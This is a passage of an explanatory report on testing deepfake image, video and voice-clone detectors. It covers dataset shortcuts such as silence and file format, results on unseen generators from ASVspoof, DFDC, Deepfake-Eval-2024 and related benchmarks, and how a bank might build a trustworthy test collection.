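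One well-studied shortcut is in ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset that many researchers use to train and compare voice detectors. Its genuine recordings have longer silences at the beginning and end than most of its fakes, because speech generators usually produce little silence there. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network using only the length of each clip's opening silence. The network had an equal error rate of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

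They then checked whether full detectors depended on silence too. One they trained on the original audio had an equal error rate of 7.4% on the original test clips and 35.3% after they trimmed the silence from those clips. Some of that increase may come from removing useful evidence along with the shortcut, because real silence contains faint background noise that a generator may fail to imitate. Müller and colleagues object to the difference in the duration of the silence, which has nothing to do with how a cloned voice sounds.

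A shortcut can also change which of two detectors looks better. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on the output of each layer of a 12-layer general-purpose speech model. When the classifiers were trained on the original audio, trimming silence from only the test clips raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. When the researchers trimmed both the training and the test audio, about a fifth of the pairs of layers changed places in the ranking. The best layer stayed the best at their main setting, but two others fell to near the bottom. If the layers were competing products, a buyer comparing two of them could in some cases have chosen the wrong one.

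More data doesn't necessarily help. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) reports that combining datasets did not remove detectors' dependence on the gaps around speech. Trimming those gaps during training removed that dependence but made the detector considerably worse overall, so vendors may be reluctant to do it.

### File formats and the criticism of GenImage

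GenImage, which combines real photographs with a roughly equal number of fakes from eight generators, also has a shortcut. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, pointed out that the photographs are JPEG files, a format that discards some detail and leaves faint traces, while the fakes are PNG files, which discard nothing. The fakes also come in only four sizes, all square, while the photographs vary widely in size.

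When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the fakes, detectors trained on GenImage began to classify them as real. Compression could have caused this by destroying the traces that generators leave, so they also compressed real portraits that had been stored as PNG files. A detector trained on fakes from the image generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of the portraits before compression, 94.8% after light compression, and 100% after heavy compression. Real portraits have no generator traces to lose, so the detector must have been treating compression as a sign of authenticity.

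They then retrained detectors on images with matching compression and similar sizes. One design's average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable, because they also lightly compressed the uncompressed test images for the retrained detectors. Still, the gain suggests that the shortcut had kept the detectors from learning something more useful.

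GenImage is not unusual in this. All six datasets that Grommelt and colleagues compared stored their fakes as PNG files, while most of the real images had been JPEG-compressed. Matching the file types isn't enough. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the images were JPEGs, but the real ones used one table of compression settings and the fakes another. A program could have sorted them from the file headers without reading any pixels. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on this set, and the researchers concede that they can't tell how much of that came from compression history.

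A common remedy is to re-encode every file in the same way. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports re-encoding GenImage after one detector's AUC had implausibly risen under heavy compression. Re-encoding halved the increase, from 0.022 to 0.011, and most of the remainder came from one generator's low-resolution images. The detectors' ranking didn't change, so fixing a shortcut doesn't always overturn a result. Re-encoding still leaves a small difference, as Grommelt and colleagues mention in connection with training, because it compresses the photographs a second time and the fakes only once.

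The bank would do better to put cloned and genuine recordings through the same steps from the start. Staff can play each clone down a real telephone line into the bank's recorder, then cut the clones and the genuine calls in the same way. They can also record some scripts in their own voices and send those recordings from the same laptops down the same line. If a detector flags many of these genuine recordings, it is probably reacting to the route rather than to cloning. This is the same idea as compressing the real portraits.

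The team can easily check its work before involving any vendor by training a simple classifier on only each file's length, loudness, opening silence and bit rate, then testing it on recordings held back from training. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the collection needs more work.

### An audit with general-purpose models

That check finds only the shortcuts that somebody thought to measure. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, used a broader one. They took large models trained on ordinary video, images or speech, but not on deepfake detection, and did not train them any further. Each layer of such a model turns a clip into a list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers trained a linear classifier, which uses only a weighted sum of those numbers, to separate real clips from fake ones. They then compared its results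 with published results for specialised detectors.

| Benchmark | Measure | Linear classifier on a frozen model | Best specialised detector listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench (AI-generated video) | AUC | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++ (manipulated faces) | AUC | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| ASVspoof 2019 (speech) | Equal error rate | 4.8% | 4.0% |

In the video test, the classifier was trained on fakes from only one generator and tested on fakes from 31. It still beat eight of the ten best detectors the benchmark's creators listed. In the face test, it beat seven of the eight listed. Pagon and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores largely reflect a general understanding of video, images or speech, and that a high score is weak evidence of forensic skill.

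This goes a little further than the results do. A model that has learned what natural speech sounds like may pick up genuine traces of synthesis, which a detector should use, and the audit can't separate those traces from shortcuts. On ASVspoof 2019, at least part of the signal is probably silence, given what Elabid and Arar found with a similar speech model. The figures in the table also come from whichever layer did best on the test data, so they somewhat overstate the linear classifier's performance. The audit covers only one main benchmark for each medium.

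The method is still useful to a buyer. If a free model and a linear classifier perform almost as well as a commercial product on the bank's clones, either the product adds little or the collection is too easy to show what it adds. The bank would need harder examples to find out which.

The audit also suggests where to find them. On English clips from 84 speech generators, the linear classifier caught 88.8% on average, but only 39.2% of those from DeepGram and 48.2% of those from Kyutai-TTS. (All the clips were fake, so there is no false alarm rate.) Generators were easier to detect when their output lay closer to the fakes in the training data than to the real recordings. Adding another generator of that kind makes the collection larger but may add very little to the test. The team could instead give priority to generators whose clips the classifier often misses, though a particular product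 may detect them easily.

### Estimating the share of attacks from unseen tools

The fraud files can also give a rough idea of how much the collection lacks. Suppose they contain 200 cloned calls, investigators have worked out which tool made each one, and 14 tools appear exactly once. The Good-Turing rule, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed as wartime codebreakers, estimates the chance that the next attack will come from a tool not yet in the files:

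number of tools seen exactly once ÷ number of incidents = 14 ÷ 200 = 7%

We can see why this works by picking one of the 200 incidents at random and pretending that it happened last. Its tool would have been new to the bank only if no other incident in the files involved that tool, which is true of 14 of the 200.

Suppose also that the six tools in the bank's collection made 130 of the 200 calls. Then the collection covers about 65% of attacks. About 7% will come from tools that the bank has never recorded, and the remaining 28% from tools that are in the fraud files but missing from the collection. The team can start adding those missing tools immediately.

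The estimate depends on a small number of rare cases. If three of the 14 tools had each turned up once more, it would have been 5.4%. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, warn that the estimate can vary widely in small samples. They propose a correction that moves it towards 50%, most strongly when the rare cases are least reliable. In their worked example, 15 answers from a language model fall into six meanings, three of which appear once. The basic rule gives 20%, the corrected one gives 20.4%, and the true figure is 21%. How the bank's investigators count tools may well affect the result more than any correction. If they count every new version of a tool as a separate tool, they will record many more that appear only once.

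The rule also assumes that the incidents are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) sets out. Fraud fits this assumption poorly. A gang may make dozens of calls with one tool, so it would be safer to count campaigns than calls. If the 200 calls came from 60 campaigns, and 18 tools appeared in only one campaign each, the estimate would rise to 30%. The files also contain only attacks that somebody noticed, so the rule estimates the chance that the next *noticed* attack will come from a new tool, and it leaves out tools that nobody ever catches.

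An adaptive attacker violates the assumption more severely, because buying a detector changes the distribution of attacks. Before the bank installs one, about 93% of attacks come from tools in its files. If the detector blocks most of those clones, and the fraudsters behind half of that 93% switch to new tools, the share from unseen tools rises from 7% to 53.5%. As with the miss rate, the bank can't measure that change in advance from the data it already has.

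Software testers have met a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. Greybox fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and build further inputs from them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing when the intended level of safety would require a run orders of magnitude longer. The paper offers estimators that allow for the adaptation, but a fuzzer adapts by rules its designers wrote down, and the bank doesn't have the fraudsters' rules. A low Good-Turing estimate should therefore give the bank little reassurance, though it can still treat a high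 one as a clear warning.

### A record for each example

All of these checks depend on knowing where each recording came from. The team can keep that information in a spreadsheet with one row per recording, starting on the day it adds the recording, because much of it is hard to reconstruct later. A few rows might look like this:

| Recording | Source | Generator | Date made | Processing | Who may have seen it |
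|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | Bank archive | None (genuine) | 3 March 2026 | Telephone line, bank recorder | Bank staff |
| 0977 | Fraud file, after a customer complaint | Unknown | 19 June 2026 | Telephone line, bank recorder | Bank staff, police, the fraudster |
| 1034 | Made by staff | Tool B, version 2.1 | 2 November 2026 | Laptop, telephone line, bank recorder | Bank staff, maker of tool B, first vendor |
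| 1102 | Public dataset | System named in the dataset | 2019 | Download, telephone line, bank recorder | Anyone |

The processing column can reveal a possible shortcut before anyone runs a detector. In these rows, the staff-made clone passed through a laptop and the genuine call did not, so the team also needs genuine speech sent from the same laptops. The generator column supplies the counts for the Good-Turing estimate, and "unknown" is a better entry there than a guess. The dates let the team set aside clips from newer generators for a separate test.

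The last column needs the most upkeep. Recording 1034 stopped being secret from the first vendor once the bank ran it on that vendor's servers, so the bank should not count it as secret when testing that vendor's next version. If tool B runs online, its maker may also have a copy, which is a good reason for staff to clone their own voices rather than customers' voices.

Some public datasets include part of this record. BitMind has released 50,399 AI-generated images from 78 contributors, and Miyachi and Uys report that each image comes with its prompt, the week it was created and information about its origin. Some contributors did not disclose how they made their images, so the generator is sometimes unknown.

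## How image and video detectors did on material they had not seen

Even with a careful record of every clip, the bank has to guess how far a result on its collection applies to other material. Researchers have measured this most often with images and video, by taking detectors that did well on one collection and testing them on another. Those detectors use different traces from those in a telephone call, but their buyers face the same problem.

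### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In September 2019 Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities announced a contest to detect videos in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. The contest ran from December 2019 to the end of March 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and offered $1 million in prizes. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models.

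Facebook filmed paid actors and made most of the fakes itself. A public leaderboard ranked the entries during the contest, and a separate hidden set decided the winners. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, describe what went into each set:

| Set | Clips | Source | What was new compared with the training clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | Facebook's actors | – |
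| Public test | 4,000 | Facebook's actors | Other actors, one unseen generator (StyleGAN), blurring, overlays and other alterations |
| Hidden test, first half | About 5,000 | Facebook's actors | Other actors again, and further alterations |
| Hidden test, second half | About 5,000 | The internet | Potentially everything |

The best model on the public set scored 82.56%. A different model, by Selim Seferbekov, won on the hidden set with 65.18%, after ranking fourth on the public leaderboard. Meta does not report how the public leader did on the hidden set, so the 17-point gap does not show how much any one detector's score fell.

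It is also unclear what the two percentages measure. Meta's announcement calls them accuracy. Facebook AI's page for the dataset calls the same two numbers average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fakes above genuine clips. But Kaggle ranked the entries by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.69. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and

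e^(−0.42798) = 0.6518

So 65.18% is probably the log loss turned into a percentage, a kind of average of the probabilities that the model gave to the right answers. This differs from accuracy, because a detector that gave the right answer a 65% probability on every clip would score 65% while classifying every clip correctly. The figure also seems unlikely to be average precision, because the best models reached an average precision of 75.3% on the internet clips alone, which were the harder half.

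Nearly all of the difference between the two headline figures comes from the internet clips, which made up half of the hidden set. On those clips the winner's log loss was 0.661, or 52% by the same conversion, hardly better than guessing. On the half that Facebook had filmed, it was 0.198, or 82%, about level with the best public score.

Those clips probably included fakes from unseen generators, but both the fakes and the genuine clips also differed from the training data in many other ways. Meta had added makeup tutorials, paintings and other material that it expected to confuse detectors. The half that Meta filmed contained no new generator, since it left out StyleGAN. Only the actors and some extra alterations, such as grayscale and two face filters, were new. No part of the contest changed only the generator, so nobody can say how much of the drop unseen generators caused.

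The best AUC on the internet clips was 0.734, still well above guessing. Combined with a log loss near 0.69, this suggests the models could rank the clips to some extent but were far too confident when they were wrong.

The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. Dolhansky and colleagues still found that good public scores went with good hidden scores. That pattern can hold across the whole field because the entries varied enormously, and about 40% of the final submissions did worse than answering 50% every time. But the top ten on the hidden set had converted scores between 64% and 65%, so a very small change could reorder them. A bank comparing three respectable products faces much the same problem. Its test can rule out a bad detector, but a small lead on its own clips is weak evidence of a lead on other material.

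### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Facebook had made most of its fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people came across in 2024, collected from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where anyone could submit a suspicious item for checking. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

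Chandra and colleagues ran three open-source detectors for each medium, first on the datasets their makers had used and then on the new collection. They also retrained each detector on 60% of the collection and tested it on the other 40%. The figures below are average AUCs for the three detectors, with the best commercial product for comparison.

| Medium | Makers' own test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining | Best commercial product |
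|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The paper summarises the first two columns as drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These drops are relative, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half its AUC ends up near 0.5, which is about as good as guessing. The paper's results give a drop of about 41% for video rather than 50%, though this hardly changes the conclusion.

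The audio result matters most to the bank. All three audio detectors got their near-perfect scores on ASVspoof 2019, a dataset in which silences help reveal which recordings are fake. On audio from real circulation, one of them rated genuine recordings as more likely to be fake than actual fakes more often than the reverse.

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found something similar with over 500,000 new face swaps. Fewer than half of the six open-source detectors it tested had an AUC above 0.6. Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, which sells identity checks and so has some interest in free detectors looking weak, but they have published their code and data.

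#### The commercial products

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, none of which had seen the test data. A careful buyer would test products in much the same way and would face the same budget problem. Running all 22 models on the whole collection cost too much, so the team ran them on part of it and ran only the best two for each medium on all of it.

The best products classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images correctly. The image product almost never flagged a genuine picture but missed 29% of the fakes, and the audio product missed 16% of the fakes. No product reached 90%, the accuracy the team thought human analysts should manage, based on how rarely its own labellers disagreed. Each product was the best of six or eight models for its medium. The contracts kept the winners' names secret, so a buyer who picked one of the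 seven companies at random should expect lower accuracy.

#### What retraining shows

The gain from retraining is encouraging, particularly for audio. But the test was like the bank giving a vendor 360 of the 600 clones and testing its detector on the other 240. Most of the techniques in the test material probably also appeared in the training material, and users had flagged all of it in the same year. The result shows that detectors can learn to catch a new kind of fake once they have examples of it.

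New generators appear to have caused part of the original failure. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other clips. After the detectors were retrained on a collection that included such clips, the gap shrank to 5.4%.

Some weaknesses remained after retraining. Background music lowered the audio detectors' accuracy by about 18%, mostly because they missed more fakes. A fraudster can add music for free, so the bank could reasonably include some voice clones with a radio playing in its own test collection.

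#### Hard cases and borrowed labels

People mostly submitted items to TrueMedia.org when they could not tell whether the items were real, so the collection has a disproportionate share of convincing fakes and strange-looking genuine items. The false alarm rates in this test are probably higher than a bank would see, because its ordinary callers are nothing like those genuine items. The miss rates are harder to judge. Like many fakes in the collection, a fraudster's clone has to convince somebody, but fakes too good to arouse suspicion would never have reached the site.

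The audio labels have a different problem. Where the team could not trace a recording to a reliable source, it labelled the recording fake only if a listener heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. If a clone of unknown origin fooled every commercial detector, the team would most likely have marked it "unknown" and excluded it, so the test set leaves out the fakes that the products miss. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the audio set easier, and it could partly explain why audio products did better than the others.

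### Newer tests

#### The SAFE video challenge

The SAFE Synthetic Video Detection Challenge came closer than the Facebook contest to isolating the effect of the generator. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues describe it in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (DFRWS digital forensics conference, 2026). The organisers took still frames and descriptions from real videos and gave the same ones to ten video generators, so the fakes showed much the same things as the genuine clips. They added fakes from three more unusual systems. Entrants received no data. They submitted programs, which the organisers ran without an internet connection, and saw scores for six of the 13 generators under false names. The organisers kept the other seven hidden until the end.

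Twelve teams made over 600 submissions in 90 days during 2025, and the best final AUC was 0.93. The top five teams averaged 0.94 on the six generators with leaderboard scores and 0.84 on the seven withheld ones. The withheld group included the three unusual systems, one that animates a face from speech and two that simulate physical scenes. Without those three, the average on withheld generators is still only 0.86, so they explain little of the gap, though tuning to the leaderboard might explain much of it. The other four withheld generators also differ in that all are closed products, whereas several on the leaderboard were open models that teams could run themselves.

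A drop from 0.94 to 0.84 is much smaller than any in Deepfake-Eval-2024. A team from the DASH Lab at Sungkyunkwan University trained on fakes from a single generator and still reached an overall AUC of 0.88. Trapeznikov and colleagues were surprised by how well the detectors transferred.

Ordinary handling of the files lowered detectors' scores about as much as a new generator did. In a second task, the organisers altered both real and fake clips in 14 ways, and the best AUC fell to 0.82. Recompressing the clips with H.264, a common video format, lowered the top teams' average from 0.88 to 0.77. Playing a clip on a screen and filming it lowered the average to 0.62. Even on unaltered clips, no detector was usable at false alarm rates below 1%, which a bank would need because so few of its calls are clones.

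#### Political deepfakes

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos of political subjects that had circulated since 2018. Detectors from universities and US government programmes reached an AUC of at most 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Four commercial image tools scored between 0.94 and 0.96, but the best of three commercial tools tested on video scored only 0.78.

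The image scores are the best results so far for commercial products on circulating material, but the images may not have been new to the products. Most dated from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ran the tools in September 2025, so vendors had plenty of time to collect well-known political fakes and train on them. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, did slightly better than any of the commercial image tools, and Lin and colleagues suggest that such models benefit from looking things up online. Fact-checkers have written about many of these pictures, but an online search would find nothing about a call that reached the bank that morning.

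There were also very few genuine items. A model that answered "fake" to everything got 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos right, which implies only about 32 genuine items in each set. No commercial tool was more accurate than that on video. Reality Defender, the most accurate image tool, appears to have flagged four of the 32 genuine images as fake, a false alarm rate of 12.5%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 28%.

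Another of the paper's columns is easy to misread. It gives Hive's video tool a "false acceptance rate" of 66%, and the paper describes this as a tendency to call real videos fake. But the model that always answered "fake" has a rate of zero in the same column, so the column must show the share of fake videos passed as real. Hive's tool missed about 93 of 141 fake videos and wrongly flagged only about three of the 32 real ones. A buyer who relied on the paper's description would raise the tool's threshold for flagging a video when it should be lowered.

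#### VendorBench-100

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) names the vendors, which most tests of commercial products do not. It tested 36 models on 100 images picked by hand to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 real. The five commercial products had a median AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for the seven general-purpose AI models and 0.57 for the 24 open-source detectors.

With 21 real images, the test gives only a rough indication of each product's false alarm rate. Neural Defend, which came first, wrongly flagged three of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 35% for its false alarm rate. Three other vendors flagged none, but a product that flags 13% of genuine images would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 21. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each model once and give no confidence intervals. They describe the collection as a stress test rather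 than an estimate of accuracy in use.

The results are most informative when compared with those of Lin and colleagues, who tested two of the same vendors. The AUC of Hive's image detector fell only slightly, from 0.94 on the political images to 0.90 on these, but its miss rate rose from 18.5% to 70%. Reality Defender's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.89, and its miss rate rose from 5.5% to 16.5%. The products may have changed between the two tests, and the researchers may not have read the vendors' scores in exactly the same way. Still, the comparison suggests that a detector can keep most of its ability to rank fakes above genuine items while the threshold that suited one collection fails badly on the next.

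### Detectors that carried over well

Other results are much more favourable. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) built a detector called GenD by adjusting 0.03% of the parameters of a large general-purpose image model. They trained it only on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset with four kinds of face manipulation, then tested it on 14 other benchmarks released between 2019 and 2025. The best version had an average AUC of 0.916, which shows that new generators do not always defeat older detectors.

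The 14 benchmarks were not entirely unseen, because Yermakov and colleagues used other clips from four of the same dataset families to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The best version averaged 0.857 on those four benchmarks and 0.940 on the other ten, so including the four did not inflate the overall average.

The age of the fakes seems to matter more. The best version of GenD averaged 0.815 on the two benchmarks from 2025, compared with 0.933 on the twelve earlier ones. Buyers care most about the newest fakes, but two benchmarks can't establish a trend. Yermakov and colleagues conclude that detection has not become steadily harder over the years, and GenD scored 0.98 on one benchmark from 2024. They also found that a detector trained only on 2025 fakes did poorly on older ones, which is a good reason for the bank to keep its old clones when it adds new ones.

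GenD also appears in VendorBench-100, where its AUC was 0.597. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.47 to 0.73, so the result is compatible with guessing but not with an AUC of 0.9. The test isn't entirely fair, because GenD's makers designed it for manipulated faces in video, while the VendorBench images include wholly synthetic pictures and small edits to real scenes, and most of the images are tiny. But a buyer could easily misapply a detector in the same way, by assuming that one that works on 14 benchmarks will work on any fake.

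#### The retuned baseline

Chandra and colleagues found that, after retraining, one simple image detector, a general-purpose vision model with a single added layer, classified only 63% of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images correctly. Always answering "fake" would get 61%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tried the same approach with other vision models, retrained all of the layers, and chose the training settings more carefully. They reached 81%, one point below the best commercial product.

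Some of the weakness that Chandra and colleagues found in open-source image detectors was therefore due to poor tuning. A vendor who blames poor tuning for its score on a buyer's test may also be right, so the bank should let vendors configure their own products before it scores them. But the 81% comes from training on 60% of the collection and testing on the rest, while the commercial products had seen none of it. The commercial score is close to 81% and is better evidence of performance on unfamiliar fakes.

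#### Held-out generators in TalkingHeadBench

*TalkingHeadBench* (Xiong, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on videos from six recent generators, each showing a person speaking to the camera. One protocol left the generator used for testing out of the training data and kept the other conditions the same. Under this protocol, three of the seven detectors had an AUC of at least 0.96 on every generator. Another, HiFi-Net, fell from 0.92 to 0.48 on the generator Hallo2. Two buyers who tested different products on the same unseen generator could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about detectors in general.

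The successful detectors differ more at strict thresholds. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, one of the three, TALL, caught 98% of the fakes from the generator EMOPortraits when it had trained on that generator. It caught 40% when it hadn't, although its AUC was still 0.97. The 40% is a rough figure because the whole benchmark has only 2,312 genuine videos, so a rate of 0.1% allows at most two false alarms. Still, the result agrees with the other evidence that AUC falls last.

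The researchers deliberately made the test harder. They discarded about 63% of the videos they generated, mostly for visible flaws, and also removed any video that four existing detectors all flagged with high confidence. The labelling rule in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had the opposite effect, because it tended to remove fakes that detectors missed. In both cases, the choice of examples depended partly on the output of existing detectors, and the scores partly reflect that choice. However, heat maps suggested that the detectors relied more on the background as the generators improved, so some of the high scores may come from this shortcut.

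### The average generator and the one an attacker picks

Some detectors built on large pretrained models transfer well to new generators. But a buyer cannot assume that a product will transfer because it scores well on familiar fakes. The open-source detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had scored well on familiar fakes and still transferred poorly. The results depend on the product, the generator, what was done to the file before it reached the detector, and the threshold.

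Almost all of the headline figures are averages over many generators, but a fraudster needs only one that evades the detector. The table uses the SAFE results to compare each team's average AUC on unaltered clips with its AUC on the generator it detected least well.

| Team | Average, six leaderboard generators | Average, seven withheld generators | Worst withheld generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
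| ISPL-Realynx | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| DASH | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LEmma1727 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Truebees | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

ISPL-Realynx has the best average on withheld generators, but GRIP-UNINA is the safer choice if attackers can find each detector's weakest point. The last three teams have respectable averages but are close to guessing on their worst generator. The detectors also have different weak points. ISPL-Realynx had its worst score on a simulator called PhysicalAI, while DASH had an AUC of 0.98 on it.

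Even the last column may overstate how well the detectors would do against a fraudster, because it gives the worst result from seven generators that the organisers did not choose to beat any particular detector. The people who made the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and the political database were presumably trying to fool viewers, and probably few of them had these detectors in mind. Yermakov and colleagues say they did not test GenD against attacks designed to evade it. The good results are therefore evidence about new tools that the bank encounters by chance, and much weaker evidence about a tool that a fraudster keeps using because it gets past the bank's detector.

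## How voice detectors did on attacks they had not seen

ASVspoof, a series of challenges that an international group of speech researchers has run since 2015, is the closest thing to a long-run test of the bank's problem. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, software that checks whether a caller sounds like the customer, and a spoof is fake or replayed speech meant to fool it. Every edition has tested detectors on attacks missing from the training data, but how those attacks differed from the ones in training has varied a lot between editions.

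In the challenge papers, a "miss" is a genuine recording that the detector rejects and a "false alarm" is a fake that it accepts, which is the reverse of how a buyer uses the terms.

### 2015: ten attacks, one of which mattered

*ASVspoof*, by Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues, describes the ten algorithms, S1 to S10, that the organisers used to make fakes for the first edition. Entrants received examples of only the first five. S1, S2 and S5 were simple kinds of voice conversion, which alters one person's speech to sound like another's. S3 and S4 were the same speech synthesiser, trained on 20 or 40 sentences from the person it imitated. Of the five withheld algorithms, S6 to S9 were more advanced kinds of voice conversion, and S10 was MaryTTS, a free program that joins short pieces of recorded speech.

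Sixteen teams entered. The table gives equal error rates for three of the four best entries.

| Entry | Known attacks, S1–S5 | Unknown attacks, S6–S9 | Unknown attack S10 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | 0.408% | 0.394% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| B | 0.008% | 0.009% | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| D | 0.003% | 0.003% | 26.1% | 2.6% |

The winner's average error was five times as high on the unknown attacks as on the known ones. One unknown attack, S10, accounts for all of the difference, so the gap does not show a general weakness against new attacks. Eleven of the 16 teams averaged below 1% error on S6 to S9, but no team got below 8% on S10, where the median was above 30%.

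The likely reason is that S6 to S9 weren't very new. All four produced sound with STRAIGHT, a vocoder (the component that turns a description of speech into audio) that S1 to S4 also used. A detector that had learned to recognise STRAIGHT could catch all eight. S10 used no vocoder, and its output was made of real speech.

Listening to the clips wouldn't have given the organisers much warning. In an experiment with 100 English speakers, an automatic detector beat the listeners on every attack except S10. A clone that sounds crude to the bank's staff can still get past the product.

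Researchers later found a way of analysing the audio that cut the error on S10 to 1.1%, but by then the data were public and they knew which attack to work on.

### 2019: familiar parts, simulated rooms

The 2017 edition dealt with replay, where the attacker plays a recording of the real customer. The 2019 edition covered both replayed and synthetic speech, with 13 synthetic attacks in the final test. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) groups these attacks by how much of each one the entrants could have seen before. Known attacks were identical to those in the training data. Varied attacks shared one of two main components with a training attack, either the model that plans the speech or the generator that turns the plan into sound. In wholly unknown attacks, both were new.

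Errors did not rise across the three groups, though one would expect them to. The top five entries did about as well on the wholly unknown attacks as on the known ones, and sometimes better. Results on the varied attacks were widely scattered, largely because of A17, a voice-conversion system. It was the hardest attack to detect for all the leading entries and for both of the organisers' baseline detectors.

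The organisers scored each detector together with a speaker-verification system, on a scale from 0 (neither makes an error) to 1 (the detector is no help).

| Detector | Cost over all attacks | Cost on A17 |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect detector | 0.063 | 0.422 |
| T05, winner | 0.069 | 0.442 |
| T45, second place | 0.110 | 0.778 |
| T45's best single model | 0.156 | 0.991 |
| Organisers' baseline B02 | 0.261 | 0.657 |

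Even a perfect detector would have a cost of 0.422 on A17, because the speaker-verification system makes errors of its own. The winner was close to that limit, so A17 was detectable. But T45's model, the best single model in the challenge, barely helped against A17, and the baseline did better despite being much weaker overall. A buyer choosing between those two on overall cost would have picked T45's model, which an attacker using A17 could get past more easily.

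The replay part shows how misleading a simulated test can be. The organisers simulated replays in rooms of different sizes and added some real replays that did not count towards the ranking. The winning entry's equal error rate was 0.39% on the simulated replays and 30.7% on the real ones. One baseline's rate rose only from 11.0% to 12.7%, so it did better on real replays than any of the leading entries. Nautsch and colleagues think background noise in the real recordings is the most likely cause of the higher error rates.

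### 2021: new sources of genuine speech

In 2021 the organisers added a deepfake track for detecting fake speech posted online rather than played to a bank. Entrants had to train on the 2019 data. The final test had more than 100 attack algorithms, several kinds of audio compression, and recordings from two outside collections, the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020.

During the contest, entrants could check their progress on a smaller set that came only from the 2019 database. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that 23 of 33 systems had equal error rates below 10% on that set, and the best had a rate below 1%. On the final test, every system had a rate above 15%.

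It would be natural to blame the hundred-odd attacks. But Liu and colleagues also recalculated the errors with genuine and fake recordings from different sources, and for the winning entry the results were:

| Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 database | 2019 database | 0.3% |
| 2019 database | Voice Conversion Challenges | 0.6% |
| 2020 Voice Conversion Challenge | All | 17.0% |
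| 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge | All | 23.4% |

Fakes from the new sources hardly raised the error when the genuine speech was familiar, but the error was high when the genuine speech was unfamiliar. The detector seems to have treated real speech as fake, or nearly so, because the recordings were unlike those it had trained on.

The 0.6% is probably too low, because the 2019 database has the silence shortcut. Errors rose substantially when the organisers removed silences from a hidden part of the test.

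This is one of the more hopeful results for the bank, because the bank can use its archived calls to find out whether a product works badly with its callers or its telephone line.

Another track in 2021 sent the recordings over real telephone and internet lines. Detectors still mostly worked, but not against every attack. For a voice-conversion attack called A18, the median cost for the top ten systems rose from about 0.4 with no transmission to over 0.8 on the public telephone network. The bank could miss this kind of problem if it tested every attack on clean audio but tested only an easy attack over the telephone.

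### ASVspoof 5

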